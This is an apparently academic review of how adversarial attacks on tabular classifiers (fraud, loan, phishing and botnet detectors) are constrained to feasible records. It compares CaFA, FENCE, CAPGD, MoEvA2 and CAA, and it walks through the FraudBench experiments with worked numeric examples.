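If an attacker raises Sam's income to 57,000 and leaves the tax at 6,800, Sam lives in the same state as Jeff, earns more and pays less tax. All three conditions hold, so the checker rejects the altered row. If the attacker also changes Sam's state to New York, the row passes. The only New Yorker in the table is Alice, who earns less than Sam and pays less tax. Passing the check doesn't show that such a taxpayer could exist, only that the table has no New Yorker whose income and tax conflict with Sam's.

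### How CaFA finds and ranks its rules

A mining program lists the comparisons it may use, then notes which of them are true for each pair of records. The result is the evidence set. The program then looks for small groups of comparisons that are never all true for the same pair. Each such group is a denial constraint. Small groups are enough because adding a comparison to a valid constraint only weakens it.

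The number of candidates is huge even for a small table. CaFA compares only values of the same kind, such as income with income, and one of its test datasets, on bank marketing, has just 11 columns. Allowing two comparisons for each of the four categorical columns and six for each of the others still gives 50 comparisons and about 10¹⁵ possible groups, although many of these contradict themselves. Checking the pairs of rows is also slow. Livshits and colleagues note that the first mining algorithm could run for days on a million rows. CaFA uses a faster program, FastADC, from *Fast Approximate Denial Constraint Discovery* by Xiao, Tan and colleagues.

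FastADC also allows exceptions. In the full table of 15 taxpayers, Julia earns 27,000 and pays 1,400 in tax, while Jimmy, in the same state, earns 24,000 and pays 1,600. Another pair, in Illinois, also breaks the tax rule. A program that allows no exceptions has to drop the rule or add conditions until no pair breaks it. Livshits and colleagues give an example in which the rule applies only if nobody is called Julia or lives in Illinois.

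A rule's exception rate depends on whether the program counts pairs of records or single records. The tax rule fails for 2 of the 210 ordered pairs, or 0.95%, but making the table obey it would mean deleting 2 of the 15 people's records, or 13.3%. With a limit of 5%, the program keeps the rule if it counts pairs and drops it if it counts records. Ben-Tov and colleagues set their limit at 1%, but they describe it as a share of pairs in one place and a share of records in another.

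To test an altered record, CaFA compares it with rows from the training set. Each row turns a denial constraint into an ordinary rule about one record. Comparison with Jeff, for instance, gives "a Washington resident who earns over 56,000 pays over 7,800 in tax". One constraint thus produces as many rules as there are training rows, which is too many to use, so CaFA ranks them:

1. It draws 3,000 training records and takes the 10,000 constraints with the fewest conditions.
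2. It scores each constraint on four measures: how short it is, how many of its conditions typically hold for a pair of records, how many pairs break it and how many records take part in a violation. The score is a weighted sum, and the researchers chose the weights by looking at the rankings that different weights produced.
3. For each constraint, it finds the training rows that give the fewest violations.
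4. It keeps a set number of top constraints and a set number of rows for each. The main experiments used 5,000 constraints with one row each.

An automatic method therefore still relies on human judgement to set the weights and cut-offs. Some of the 5,000 mined constraints may also be redundant. The laboratory inLab FIB, at the Polytechnic University of Catalonia, reports cases in which up to 95% of mined denial constraints were redundant.

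### Valiant-style rules

An older approach starts with every possible rule and deletes those that the data contradict. In *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints*, Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2021) applied it to network and phishing data by adapting an algorithm by Leslie Valiant. They illustrate it with two fields, a network protocol (TCP or UDP) and a service (SSH, DNS or NTP). The example data contain four combinations: TCP with SSH, TCP with DNS, UDP with DNS, and UDP with NTP. The algorithm begins with all rules of the form "the protocol is in this set or the service is in that set", then deletes every rule that an observation breaks. Two of the surviving rules are "the protocol is UDP, or the service is SSH or DNS" and "the protocol is TCP, or the service is DNS or NTP". Together they exclude TCP with NTP and UDP with SSH, the two combinations missing from the data.

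A setting k limits how many values each set may contain. With the largest k, the algorithm accepts only records in its training data. With k = 1, it learns the most permissive rules it can. Sheatsley and colleagues recommend k = 1 for robustness tests because it leaves the attacker the most freedom, and they use it in their experiments. In the protocol example, however, k = 1 leaves no rules, because at least one of the four observations breaks each of the six candidates, such as "TCP or SSH". The checker would then accept TCP with NTP.

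Valiant-style rules differ from CaFA's denial constraints in three other ways. They compare a record with fixed values, whereas denial constraints compare it with other records. The algorithm discards a rule after a single exception, so one corrupted row can eliminate a correct rule. It also has to sort continuous values into bins, four to six per field in the version Ben-Tov and colleagues tested. The rules cannot detect a change within a bin, which is a serious weakness in a test built around small changes.

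### Missing rules and false rules

Any rule set can omit rules or include false ones. If a rule is missing, the checker accepts impossible records, so the tester counts errors that no attacker could cause and the robustness score is too low. A false rule makes the checker reject possible records, so the tester overlooks real attacks and the score is too high. Logicians call a rule set sound if it accepts only possible records and complete if it accepts every possible record.

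A tester can look for false rules by running the checker on clean records that weren't used to make the rules. These records are real, so any rejection is a mistake unless the record contains an error. CaFA's chosen rules rejected 11.7% of unseen records in the bank data, 4.6% in a phishing dataset and 15.3% in a census dataset on income. Each rule has few exceptions, but they add up. For example, twenty rules that each reject a different 1% of real records reject 20% in total.

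Missing rules are harder to find because nobody has a collection of impossible records. Ben-Tov and colleagues made their own. They took four "golden" rules for the bank data from earlier work, altered real records so that each broke one of these rules, and counted how often the mined rules caught the violation. They used only records that the mined rules had accepted before the change. The results, from a sample of 1,500 test records, show a steep trade-off:

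| Rule set | Number of rules | Unseen real records accepted | Deliberate violations caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valiant-style | 51,000 | 99.1% | 7.9% |
| Denial constraints, small set | 100 | 99.1% | 7.1% |
| Denial constraints, chosen set | 5,000 | 88.3% | 75.1% |
| Denial constraints, largest set | 3.5 million | 14.4% | 100% |

The number of rules is a poor guide to how many violations they catch. A set of 51,000 Valiant-style rules caught about as many as 100 denial constraints did. The largest set caught every violation but also rejected six out of seven real customers.

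The golden rules themselves need checking. One requires a client with no previous contacts to have an "unknown" result for the previous campaign, which follows from what the columns mean. Two others require every student to be single and at most 35 years old, and every administrative worker to have exactly a secondary education. All or nearly all records in the dataset obey these two rules, but a married 40-year-old student is possible, and so is an administrator with a degree. The 75.1% therefore partly measures how well the mined rules reproduce patterns that happen to hold in the sample.

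The test on clean records has a different weakness. If none of 1,500 unseen records breaks a rule, the share of ordinary records that would break it is probably below 0.2%. But attackers look for unusual inputs on which the model errs, and there may be no clean records like those inputs to show that a rule is false. The range limits in *TabularBench* are an example. Hardly any ordinary applicant exceeds the highest income in a large training set, so the limit passes the test, but an applicant who lies about income can easily exceed it.

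A drop in attack success after adding rules is hard to interpret. On the bank data, CaFA's success rate fell from about 78% to about 30% as the rule set grew. Some of that fall came from removing impossible records, and some may have come from forbidding possible ones. A tester can separate the two by asking a domain expert which rule each attack in a sample of rejected attacks broke, and whether that rule is true.

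### From a valid vector to a real object

Even a record that passes every rule may match no real object, since some requirements may not be visible in the features. Ben-Tov and colleagues tried to turn attacks into working web pages. They collected 11 real phishing pages, ran several attacks on the pages' features and edited the addresses and code by hand to match. At best, they produced a working page that evaded the detector in about 55% of cases. Adding the mined rules helped no more than changing as few features as possible, because the rules had missed subtle relations between the proportions of different kinds of links. Eleven pages are too few to rank the methods, but they show that a feature vector can satisfy thousands of rules and still be impossible to turn into a working page.

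Pierazzi and colleagues set out four conditions that an attack on real objects should meet. One of the phishing pages illustrates them. The attack required an address of 113 characters instead of 112, with 14 digits instead of 15, and code that uses the "mailto" function. The researchers changed the address and put the function in a part of the page's JavaScript that never runs.

*Available transformations* are the changes the attacker can make. Someone who controls a web page can add code to it, but changing its address may mean buying a new domain. For malware, a tester may allow only additions, because removing code could break the program.

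*Preserved semantics* means that the altered object keeps its original function. A phishing page, for example, must still send passwords to the attacker. No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically, so Pierazzi and colleagues define this condition through a set of automated tests that both the original and the altered version must pass.

*Plausibility* means the object looks genuine to a person who inspects it. The edited page looked the same to visitors, but an analyst reading the source might wonder why it contains a function that nothing calls.

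*Robustness to preprocessing* means that no cleaning done before the object reaches the model undoes the attack. Formally, A(z′) = z′ for any cleaning step A and altered object z′. A detector that strips out unreachable code would delete the "mailto" function and undo that part of the attack. Pierazzi and colleagues find the same weakness in an earlier attack that added unused permissions to apps to evade Android malware detectors.

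These conditions combine feasibility with plausibility, the attacker's capability and, usually, preservation of the label. If a tester reports only that an attack failed "the problem-space constraints", readers cannot tell whether the object was impossible, harmless or merely odd.

Real changes also have side effects. Suppose an attacker has an app with features x and wants to change them by δ. After the attacker has made a sequence of changes T to the app z, the model receives

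φ(T(z)) = x + δ + η,

where η contains the side-effect features. Adding a function call to an app, for example, may also require valid parameters and imported libraries, which have features of their own. Suppose a linear detector gives an app a score of 1.0 and flags anything above 0. A new call with a weight of −1.2 would bring the score down to −0.2, and the app would pass. If the call needs two libraries with weights of 0.15 each, the score ends at 0.1 and the detector still flags the app. With other libraries, the side effects could just as well help the attacker. The same piece of code can also have different side effects in different apps, so in general the attacker has to build the altered app to find out its score.

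Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a real attack exists only if some vector that satisfies the feature rules misleads the model. They also prove that such a vector guarantees a real attack if the attacker can produce every vector that the rules allow. This condition roughly holds for digital images but generally fails for software.

When a constrained attack finds nothing, the first result justifies calling the model safe only if the search was exhaustive and none of the rules is false. The proof assumes that the feature rules follow from the real constraints. If a mined rule forbids the 40-year-old married student, such a student may be able to cause a wrong prediction even though no vector that the rules allow does.

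### What published attacks check

In the review by Dyrmishi and colleagues, 44 of the 53 studies of attacks on tabular models consider feasibility in some form. Eight ignore it, and one leaves it to future work. The studies differ widely in what they enforce:

| Requirement | Studies (of 53) |
|---|---|
| Valid types, ranges and encodings | 38 |
| Fields the attacker cannot change | 33 |
| Relations between fields | 28 |
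| All three | 13 |

Relations are the least common, probably because they take the most work to specify. Some of the 28 studies use generative models to imitate the relations in the training data instead of checking them against explicit rules. Far fewer studies consider plausibility (11) or whether the altered record keeps its original meaning (6).

Five studies enforce only types, ranges and encodings. These constraints rule out a card that is half Visa and half Mastercard, but they still allow the loan with the impossible instalment of 300.

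## How do attacks search only among feasible records?

An attack has to change two fields together to satisfy a rule that links them. For example, when a borrower asks for a smaller loan, the instalment shrinks along with the amount. PGD treats every field separately, so researchers have had to adapt or replace it. Their methods differ in the rules they can handle, the model access they need and the time they take.

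### Recalculating the dependent fields

Chernikova and Oprea (2019), in *FENCE*, group fields that depend on one another into families. In each family, the tester names a representative field from which software can work out the others. For a loan, the representative could be the amount and the dependent field the instalment. The attack then runs as follows:

1. Compute the gradient for every field the attacker may change, and pick the field with the largest one.
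2. If that field belongs to no family, move it along the gradient and project the record onto the L2 ball.
3. If it belongs to a family, move the representative field and recalculate the others.
4. If the record is now too far from the original, halve the move and try again.
5. Stop when the model gives the answer the attacker wants, or after a set number of rounds.

FENCE can keep a field within a range, keep the ratio of two fields within limits, preserve one-hot blocks and hold a weighted sum constant. If one field is the quotient of two others, the attack changes the numerator, keeps the denominator fixed and recalculates the quotient.

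It also handles summary statistics. Suppose a computer has made ten connections through one port and sent 5,000 bytes in total, with a minimum of 200 and a maximum of 900 per connection. If the attacker adds a connection of 1,292 bytes, the total rises to 6,292, the maximum becomes 1,292 and the minimum stays at 200.

Every record produced this way obeys the rules in the update code, but a tester has to write that code for each new dataset. The families must also be independent, because updating one could otherwise break a rule that links it to another.

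Chernikova and Oprea tested the method on a botnet detector that uses 756 statistics about a computer's connections, grouped into one family for each port. The attack picks a port, adds a fixed number of connections there and adjusts the number of packets in each. Its success rate reached 99% at an L2 distance of 16. One successful attack needed 12 extra connections on port 443, each sending 87 packets of 1,292 bytes to a server the attacker could choose.

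### Penalising broken rules

A tester can avoid writing update code by putting the rules into the attack's objective. The penalties that a checker uses on a finished record also work during the search. In an example from Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues (2023), in *Constrained Adaptive Attacks*, an applicant's open credit accounts cannot outnumber their total accounts. The penalty for this inequality is

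max(0, open − total),

and the penalty for the instalment equation is

| listed instalment − instalment from the formula |.

An application that lists 12 open accounts out of a total of 10 has a penalty of 2. Lowering the first number by one, or raising the second by one, reduces the penalty to 1. The attack subtracts the penalties from the model's loss, so a step that reduces a violation raises its objective. It tries to increase

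ℓ(h(x), y) − Σ penalty(x, ω),

where ℓ(h(x), y) is the model's loss and the sum runs over all the rules ω.

Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021) used this objective in an attack called CPGD, which had trouble satisfying the rules and fooling the model at the same time. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) introduced CPGD's successor, CAPGD. After each step, CAPGD repairs the record by setting the field to the value of the expression wherever a rule has the form "field = expression".

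The 10,000 loan, at 1% a month over 36 months, shows how the parts work together. As before, loan amounts run from 0 to 40,000 and instalments from 0 to 1,600, and the tester rescales both to between 0 and 1. The budget is an L2 distance of 0.05. Suppose the gradient of the loss is −3 for the amount, −4 for the instalment, −5 for the interest rate and 0 for the term. The borrower doesn't set the rate, so the attack replaces the −5 with 0. It then rescales the gradient to length 1, which gives −0.6 for the amount and −0.8 for the instalment. CAPGD's first step is twice the budget, here 0.1.

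| Stage | Amount | Instalment | Distance from original | Obeys the formula? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original loan | 10,000 | 332.14 | 0 | Yes |
| Gradient step | 7,600 | 204.14 | 0.100 | No |
| Budget projection | 8,800 | 268.14 | 0.050 | No |
| Rule repair | 8,800 | 292.29 | 0.039 | Yes |

The original loan satisfies the formula, so the penalty has no effect on this first step. Without the repair, the instalment would be 24.14 too low at the start of the next step, and the attack would have to use part of that step to correct it.

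In this example, the repair brings the loan closer to the original, but a repair can also push a record outside the budget. If the gradient step had changed only the amount, the projection would have left a loan of 8,000, exactly at the limit. Recalculating the instalment would then have lowered it to 265.71 and increased the distance to 0.065. A tester therefore has to check the distance again at the end, as well as the rules and the model's prediction.

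The repair works only for equations with a single field on one side, and it matters most where such equations are important. Simonetto and colleagues describe repairing inequalities and more complex equations as an open problem, so CAPGD relies on the penalty for those. In the 2024 study, switching the repair off barely changed results on phishing and intensive-care data, but it raised the robust accuracy of TabNet, a neural network for tables, from 6.3% to 30.4% on the Lending Club loans.

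CAPGD also halves its step size if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the objective, or if the best value has stopped improving. It runs once from the original record and once from a random point in the ball, and each step carries over part of the previous one. Across all the models and datasets in the 2024 study, CAPGD fooled the model on 6,597 records where CPGD and another gradient attack both failed, and neither of those attacks succeeded on any record where CAPGD failed.

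CPGD's results depend heavily on its implementation. In the 2023 paper, CPGD cut the accuracy of a network called RLN on the Lending Club loans from 68.1% to 1.9%, and CAPGD cut it only to 26.5%. In the 2024 paper, with the same budget, CPGD left the accuracy of an RLN model unchanged at 68.3%, so someone who tested the model only with CPGD would have concluded that it was completely robust. CAPGD cut the same model's accuracy to 0.2%. The 2023 formula for CPGD rescales the gradient at every step and the 2024 formula doesn't, which may explain part of the difference.

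### Evolutionary search

Gradient attacks don't work directly on decision trees, because a tree's output changes in jumps. MoEvA2, the other attack from the 2021 study, needs only a model's output probabilities. It keeps a population of altered copies of a record, combines and mutates them to make new ones, selects the best and repeats.

MoEvA2 compares candidates on three objectives: how much they violate the rules, how much probability the model assigns to the correct class, and how far they are from the original. It can apply any rule for which a tester can compute a penalty, even if the penalty has no gradient. Because it treats the objectives separately, it can keep an infeasible candidate that the model misclassifies alongside a feasible one that the model classifies correctly, and combining the two may produce a feasible candidate that the model misclassifies.

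MoEvA2 is slow because it makes 10,000 queries for every record at the usual settings of 100 new candidates in each of 100 generations. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy therefore combined it with CAPGD in an attack called CAA, which tries CAPGD first and runs MoEvA2 only on the records where CAPGD fails. CAA also finds more errors than either attack does by itself. In their tests, only CAPGD succeeded on 477 records, and only MoEvA2 succeeded on another 953.

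They tested CAA on phishing addresses, Lending Club loans, botnet traffic and intensive-care records, with five types of neural network for each. The budget was an L2 distance of 0.5. They attacked only the critical class, such as botnet traffic or loans that went unpaid, and an altered record counted as an error only if it satisfied every rule. These are two of the five networks for each dataset:

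| Dataset and model | Accuracy before attack | After CAPGD | After MoEvA2 | After CAA | MoEvA2 time (s) | CAA time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing, TabTransformer | 93.6% | 10.9% | 18.2% | 8.9% | 75 | 17 |
| Phishing, STG | 93.3% | 72.6% | 58.2% | 58.0% | 90 | 73 |
| Loans, RLN | 68.3% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 0.0% | 50 | 10 |
| Loans, STG | 66.4% | 55.5% | 55.4% | 53.6% | 60 | 57 |
| Botnet, TabTransformer | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% | 98 | 110 |
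| Botnet, TabNet | 96.1% | 96.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 157 | 182 |
| Intensive care, RLN | 77.5% | 61.8% | 67.7% | 60.9% | 52 | 49 |
| Intensive care, TabNet | 79.7% | 10.2% | 13.9% | 5.3% | 77 | 25 |

CAA had the lowest robust accuracy, or tied for it, in 19 of the 20 combinations. The exception was STG on the loan data, where a graph search called BF* lowered robust accuracy to 53.0%. CAA was up to five times faster than MoEvA2 because CAPGD quickly found adversarial examples for the easy records.

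On the botnet data, CAPGD never succeeded against the five networks, so running it first only wasted time. FENCE had succeeded with gradients on data from the same source, perhaps because its update code moves all the statistics for a port together, though the comparison is rough because the models and budgets differed. The distance budget doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle for CAA. When Simonetto and colleagues raised it tenfold, the TabTransformer's accuracy on botnet traffic fell only from 95.3% to 86.5%.

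A model may score high against an evolutionary search only because the search was too short. In the 2023 tests on botnet traffic, RLN's accuracy was 94.0% after 10,000 queries per record but 1.0% after 40,000. TabTransformer's accuracy stayed at 95.3% throughout.

The loan data show a case of hardness inversion, where a model appears more robust against an attacker with more freedom. In the 2024 study, raising the distance budget from 1 to 5 increased the TabTransformer's robust accuracy from 2.2% to 7.1%. At the larger budget, CAA must have missed attacks that it had found at the smaller one.

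### Attacking first and solving the rules afterwards

CaFA, the system by Ben-Tov and colleagues that mines denial constraints, works in two stages. It first finds a record that fools the model and has a valid type in every field. It then corrects any broken relations between fields.

The first stage is TabPGD, a version of PGD. It moves each ordered field by an amount proportional to the field's range, and rounds whole-number fields. For a categorical field, it adds up the gradients from all steps so far and switches to the category with the largest total. An ordered field can move by at most a thirtieth of its range, but changes of category don't count towards this limit. An optional extension repeats the attack up to 30 times and freezes the least useful field each time, so the final attack changes fewer fields.

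The second stage uses Z3, a solver that looks for values satisfying a set of logical conditions. CaFA frees as few fields as it can, never more than half, and lets the solver choose their values, starting with the fields that the rules restrict least. In the previous section's example, an attacker raised the income of Sam, a Washington taxpayer, to 57,000, so Sam now earns more than Jeff but pays less tax. If CaFA keeps the state and income fixed, the solver has to find a tax above Jeff's 7,800.

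The solver has no access to the model, so its corrections can undo the attack. On a phishing dataset, the first stage fooled a standard neural network on 99.8% of records, but only 19.3% both fooled it and obeyed the rules. After the solver ran, 78.5% of records fooled the network, and 67.0% both fooled it and obeyed the rules.

Ben-Tov and colleagues compared CaFA with earlier attacks on the same kind of network. The table gives the share of test records that an attack turned into misclassified records satisfying the mined rules:

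| Dataset | PGD followed by the solver | CPGD | MoEvA2 | CaFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing pages | 2.3% | 3.4% | 43.5% | 67.0% |
| Bank marketing | 14.1% | 10.9% | 8.8% | 28.4% |
| Census income | 8.5% | 25.4% | 20.5% | 32.5% |

CaFA also did better than MoEvA2 against TabNet on all three datasets. It took about as long per record as PGD and was much faster than MoEvA2. The solver was its main bottleneck.

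The attacks had different budgets. PGD and CPGD could move each field by up to 100 in normalised units, which is almost no limit. Moves that large probably break more rules, so some of PGD's and CPGD's failures may be due to this setting. On the phishing data, MoEvA2's successful attacks changed the most-altered ordered field by an average of 20% of its range, compared with 0.9% for CaFA. CaFA's lead therefore didn't come from larger changes to ordered fields, although its freedom to change categories may have helped.

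The success rates also include records that the network misclassified before the attack, as long as the final version satisfied the rules. On the census data, the network was wrong about 13.9% of the original records, so part of the 32.5% may not be due to the attack. Simonetto and colleagues avoid this problem by reporting accuracy both before and after the attack.

These results don't show whether CAA or CaFA is stronger, because the two studies used different datasets, rules and budgets. They also define a small change differently. If one-hot columns take the values 0 and 1, an L2 budget of 0.5 rules out every change of category, while CaFA permits all of them.

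Sheatsley and colleagues reported a 60% attack success rate on the phishing data under Valiant-style rules, and argued that such rules make models more robust. CaFA overturned this conclusion by reaching 87.6% under rules of the same type, which showed that much of the apparent robustness came from the weakness of the earlier attacks.

### What the attacker has to know

CAPGD, FENCE and CaFA all need the target model's gradients, which an outsider rarely has. An outsider can instead train a substitute model, attack it and hope the altered records also fool the target. Simonetto and colleagues tested this in their 2023 paper with substitutes whose architecture differed from the target's. They trained the substitutes on the target's full training set, on a tenth of it, or on separate data from the same distribution.

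Ordinary models for phishing addresses and loans were vulnerable in all three cases, as long as the attacker knew the feasibility rules. Without the rules, the attacks failed completely, even when the attacker had all the training data. Simonetto and colleagues plot these results only for the loans, but report the same conclusion for the other datasets. They found that knowing the rules matters more than knowing the architecture or the training data. But on botnet traffic, the attacks failed even with the rules and the full training set.

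The result partly follows from the scoring, which counts a record that breaks any rule as a failure. An attacker who edits feature vectors without knowing the rules will therefore nearly always fail. Someone who acts in the real world may not need to know the rules. For example, a borrower who asks for a smaller loan gets a valid record without seeing the instalment formula, because the lender's software computes the instalment. However, the borrower has no way to predict how the other fields will change. The finding therefore applies to attackers who plan in feature space, and less to people who try out changes on real applications.

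### Which fields the attacker can change

A change can satisfy every feasibility rule and still be one the attacker has no power to make, so testers add a mutability mask, which lists the fields the attacker controls. In a gradient attack, the mask sets the gradient of every other field to zero. In the loan example, this stopped the attack from lowering the interest rate. A mask can rule out changes to most of a record. In Chernikova and Oprea's second test, on a detector of malicious web domains, the attacker can change only 31 of 89 fields.

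Some limits need more than a yes-or-no mask. The botnet attacker can add connections but cannot remove existing ones from the log, so the tester also needs a rule that the connection count never falls.

Masks can also clash with rules between fields. A borrower can't edit the instalment directly, so a tester might freeze it along with the rate and the term. But with those three fields fixed, only the original loan amount satisfies the formula. The test would then leave out smaller loans, which a borrower could request, and the model would look more robust than it is. FENCE avoids this by treating the instalment as a dependent field, which the attacker can't set but which changes when the amount does.

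### Putting a price on each change

Two feasible changes may cost an attacker very different amounts. Kireev and colleagues proposed replacing distance limits with cost limits, and they treat an attack as a search through a graph. Each node is a feasible record, and two nodes are linked if they differ in one field. Each link is labelled with the cost of that change. For continuous fields, the search considers only a limited set of values.

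The search is greedy. At each record, it considers every change the attacker can afford and picks the one that moves the model's score furthest in the attacker's favor per dollar. It needs the model's scores but not its gradients, so it also works on decision trees.

For a dataset of online payments, Kireev and colleagues estimate that disguising the type of device costs $0.10, using a new email domain costs $0.20 and buying a different type of card on a darknet market costs $20. Suppose a detector gives a payment a fraud score of 0.80 and blocks anything above 0.50, and the effects of the changes simply add up:

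| Change | Price | Fall in fraud score | Fall per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device type | $0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Email domain | $0.20 | 0.06 | 0.30 |
| Card type | $20.00 | 0.35 | 0.0175 |

The greedy search changes the device first, then the email domain, which lowers the score to 0.69. It then has to buy the card, and the payment passes with a score of 0.34 at a total cost of $20.30. The card alone would have been enough, for $20, so the greedy search overspends by 1.5%. On the real payment data, it found attacks at the lowest possible cost in at least half of cases, but a few cost over 100 times more than necessary.

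A cost-bounded attacker has the same budget for every record. If an attack costs $20.30, an attacker with a $30 budget goes ahead whatever the size of the payment, and one with a $10 budget never does. A gain-seeking attacker goes ahead only if the gain minus the cost reaches a chosen margin. At a margin of zero, this attacker would go after a $200 payment, for a profit of $179.70, but not a $15 payment, which would mean a loss of $5.30. A test with this kind of attacker counts the first payment as vulnerable and the second as safe, even though the model can be fooled on both.

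Kireev and colleagues tested three types of model against an attacker with unlimited money and one who had to at least break even. On the payment data, the unlimited attacker succeeded on 68.2% of records on average, and the other on 56.2%. On a dataset of Twitter bots, requiring the attacker to break even cut the success rate from 87.0% to 21.6%. Most of the errors that the unlimited attacker found in the Twitter data were real, but exploiting them would have cost more than it earned.

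These figures are only as accurate as the assumed prices and gains. For the Twitter data, the gain is the bot's number of followers, which in effect values each follower at one dollar. For a dataset of home loans, the gain is the full loan amount, and the average profit is between $400,000 and $600,000. That is realistic for a fraudster who never intends to repay, but an ordinary applicant who exaggerates their income gains far less. A defender doesn't need exact prices, because a model that withstands attackers at prices that are too low also withstands them at the real ones.

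The bigger gap is that Kireev and colleagues' attacks account for prices but don't enforce relations between fields. For simplicity, the researchers avoided fields that depend on one another. Their graph wouldn't work for the Lending Club loans without changes. Altering only the amount, rate, term or instalment breaks the formula that links them, so a loan has no feasible neighbour that differs in just one of these fields. A tester would have to build the graph from actions a borrower can take, such as asking for less money or choosing a longer term, and let each link change every field that follows from the choice.

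## How much do tabular scores change when attacks must be feasible?

A tester can measure the effect of feasibility rules by attacking one model several times with the same budget, changing only how the attack handles the rules. Zeng and colleagues did this in their fraud benchmark. On one dataset, the model scored the same under unconstrained and feasible attacks. On two others, unconstrained attacks made the model look nearly useless, although feasible attacks did far less damage.

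### The FraudBench experiment

The benchmark uses four public datasets:

| Dataset | What the model predicts | Records | Share of positives | Main feasibility rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCFD | Card fraud | 284,807 | 0.17% | None |
| IEEE-CIS | Online payment fraud | 590,540 | 3.5% | One category per field, no negative amounts |
| Lending Club | Loan default | 1,340,968 | 20.0% | Instalment formula, inequalities, one term per loan |
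| Sparkov | Simulated card fraud | 1,296,675 | 0.6% | One category per field, ranges |

CCFD serves as a control. Most of its columns are anonymised mixtures of the original fields, so nobody can write meaningful rules for them.

Zeng and colleagues took a tenth of each dataset and kept a fifth of that for testing. They ran everything with three random seeds. The main model is a small neural network, and the main attack is ten steps of the gradient attack CAPGD, which can move each column by at most ε = 0.1. For numeric columns, that is a tenth of a standard deviation. They compared four protocols:

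- **A** is an unconstrained attack.
- **B** is post-hoc filtering, which checks the records from A against the rules afterwards.
- **C1** repairs the record after every step. For the loans, it recalculates the instalment. For IEEE-CIS and Sparkov, it sets the largest column in each one-hot block to 1 and the others to 0.
- **C2** adds a mutability mask to C1, which freezes fields that the attacker doesn't control.

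Accuracy is a poor measure for rare fraud, since a model that labels every CCFD payment legitimate is right 99.83% of the time. The benchmark therefore uses precision-recall AUC (PR-AUC). Precision is the share of flagged payments that are fraudulent, and recall is the share of frauds that the model flags. Lowering the threshold for flagging a payment raises recall but usually lowers precision. PR-AUC is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall as the threshold varies.

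Suppose a model ranks ten payments by suspicion, and the two frauds come first and fourth. Precision is 1/1 at the first fraud and 2/4 at the second, so the area under the precision-recall curve is roughly their average, 0.75. If an attack pushes the frauds to ninth and tenth place, the average is still 0.16. The lowest possible score is therefore above zero, and it rises with the share of frauds.

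The benchmark also counts feasible flips, which are altered records that satisfy every rule and change the model's prediction. The filtered success rate is the fraction of all flips that are feasible.

### Three datasets, three explanations

The table gives the PR-AUC of the undefended neural network, with the average number of feasible flips in brackets:

| Protocol | CCFD | IEEE-CIS | Lending Club | Sparkov |
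|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.683 | 0.433 | 0.308 | 0.626 |
| A: unconstrained | 0.598 (0) | 0.075 (0) | 0.105 (3.7) | 0.005 (0) |
| B: post-hoc filtering | 0.598 (0) | 0.433 (0) | 0.306 (3.7) | 0.626 (0) |
| C1: projection | – | 0.079 (93.7) | 0.105 (2,071.0) | 0.440 (17.0) |
| C2: projection and mask | – | 0.412 (4.3) | 0.105 (2,832.3) | 0.501 (13.0) |

On the Lending Club loans, A and C2 give the same score. Zeng and colleagues attribute this to overlap between the fields a borrower can influence, such as loan amount and income, and the fields the model relies on. An attacker who can no longer invent an impossible instalment can still change the prediction in other ways.

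The exact match also has to do with the metric. If a share p of the loans default and the model ranks every defaulter below every borrower who repays, the PR-AUC is about

1 − ((1 − p)/p) · ln(1/(1 − p)).

For p = 0.2, the minimum PR-AUC is 0.107. The published 0.105 is very close to it, and the difference may come from how the software computes the area. All three attacks pushed the model's score about as low as it could go, so PR-AUC can't be used to tell which was strongest.

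The constrained attack C2 found 2,832 flips, while post-hoc filtering under B left only 3.7, so B's count alone could make the model look almost immune. C2 also found more feasible flips than C1, even though its attacker could change fewer fields. The two attacks flipped almost the same number of predictions in total (about 2,829 under C1), but only 73.2% of C1's flips were feasible. C1 repairs only the instalment formula, and the rest of its flips broke some other rule. C2's mask apparently prevented this by freezing the fields involved.

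On Sparkov, the unconstrained attack cut the score from 0.626 to 0.005, but none of the predictions it flipped came from a feasible input. One-hot encoding helps turn the dataset's 11 fields into 75 columns, and the attack can move each column by 0.1. These small changes add up, as they do in images, but they produce a payment that belongs partly to one state and partly to several others. Repairing the categories raises the score to 0.440, which recovers about 70% of the loss, and the mask recovers another 10%.

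On IEEE-CIS, repairing the categories barely raises the score, which is 0.079 under C1. Only 45.3% of C1's altered records satisfied all the rules, so that score still includes many impossible payments. Adding the mask raises the score to 0.412, close to the 0.433 without an attack. Most of the useful information in this dataset is apparently in fields the attacker can't edit, so the unconstrained score is wrong mainly because that attack can change those fields.

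The CCFD results are much less certain. Splitting a tenth of the dataset as described leaves only about ten frauds for testing, and the clean score had a standard deviation of 0.189 across the three seeds. The attack lowered the average score without flipping any prediction. This is possible because PR-AUC depends on how the payments are ranked, and a payment can drop in the ranking without crossing the threshold.

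### What C2 leaves out

The C2 scores for IEEE-CIS and Sparkov may be too high. A budget of 0.1 is too small to change a one-hot category, so the repair step always restores the original category. The attack can therefore never switch a payment to a different type of card, even though Kireev and colleagues estimate that a fraudster can buy one for about $20. Zeng and colleagues describe their budget as a standardised stress test and leave attacker costs to future work.

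The published procedure also doesn't limit the attack to fraudulent payments. Some of the flips may be honest payments that the model classified as fraud after the attack, which wouldn't help a fraudster.

C2 gives a more useful test of defences than A. Clipping numeric values more than three standard deviations from the mean left the neural network's score on the loan dataset at 0.105 and lowered it on IEEE-CIS and Sparkov. This is unsurprising because an attack that moves values by a tenth of a standard deviation rarely creates extreme ones. Adversarial training raised the C2 score on all three datasets, with the largest gain on the loan dataset, from 0.105 to 0.316.

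### Rankings under post-hoc filtering

According to its published description, Protocol B removes infeasible records before computing the score. On IEEE-CIS and Sparkov, the unconstrained attack produced practically no feasible records, so removing the infeasible ones would have left almost nothing to score. Yet B's scores there equal the clean scores to three decimal places, so the code probably replaces each infeasible record with the original instead.

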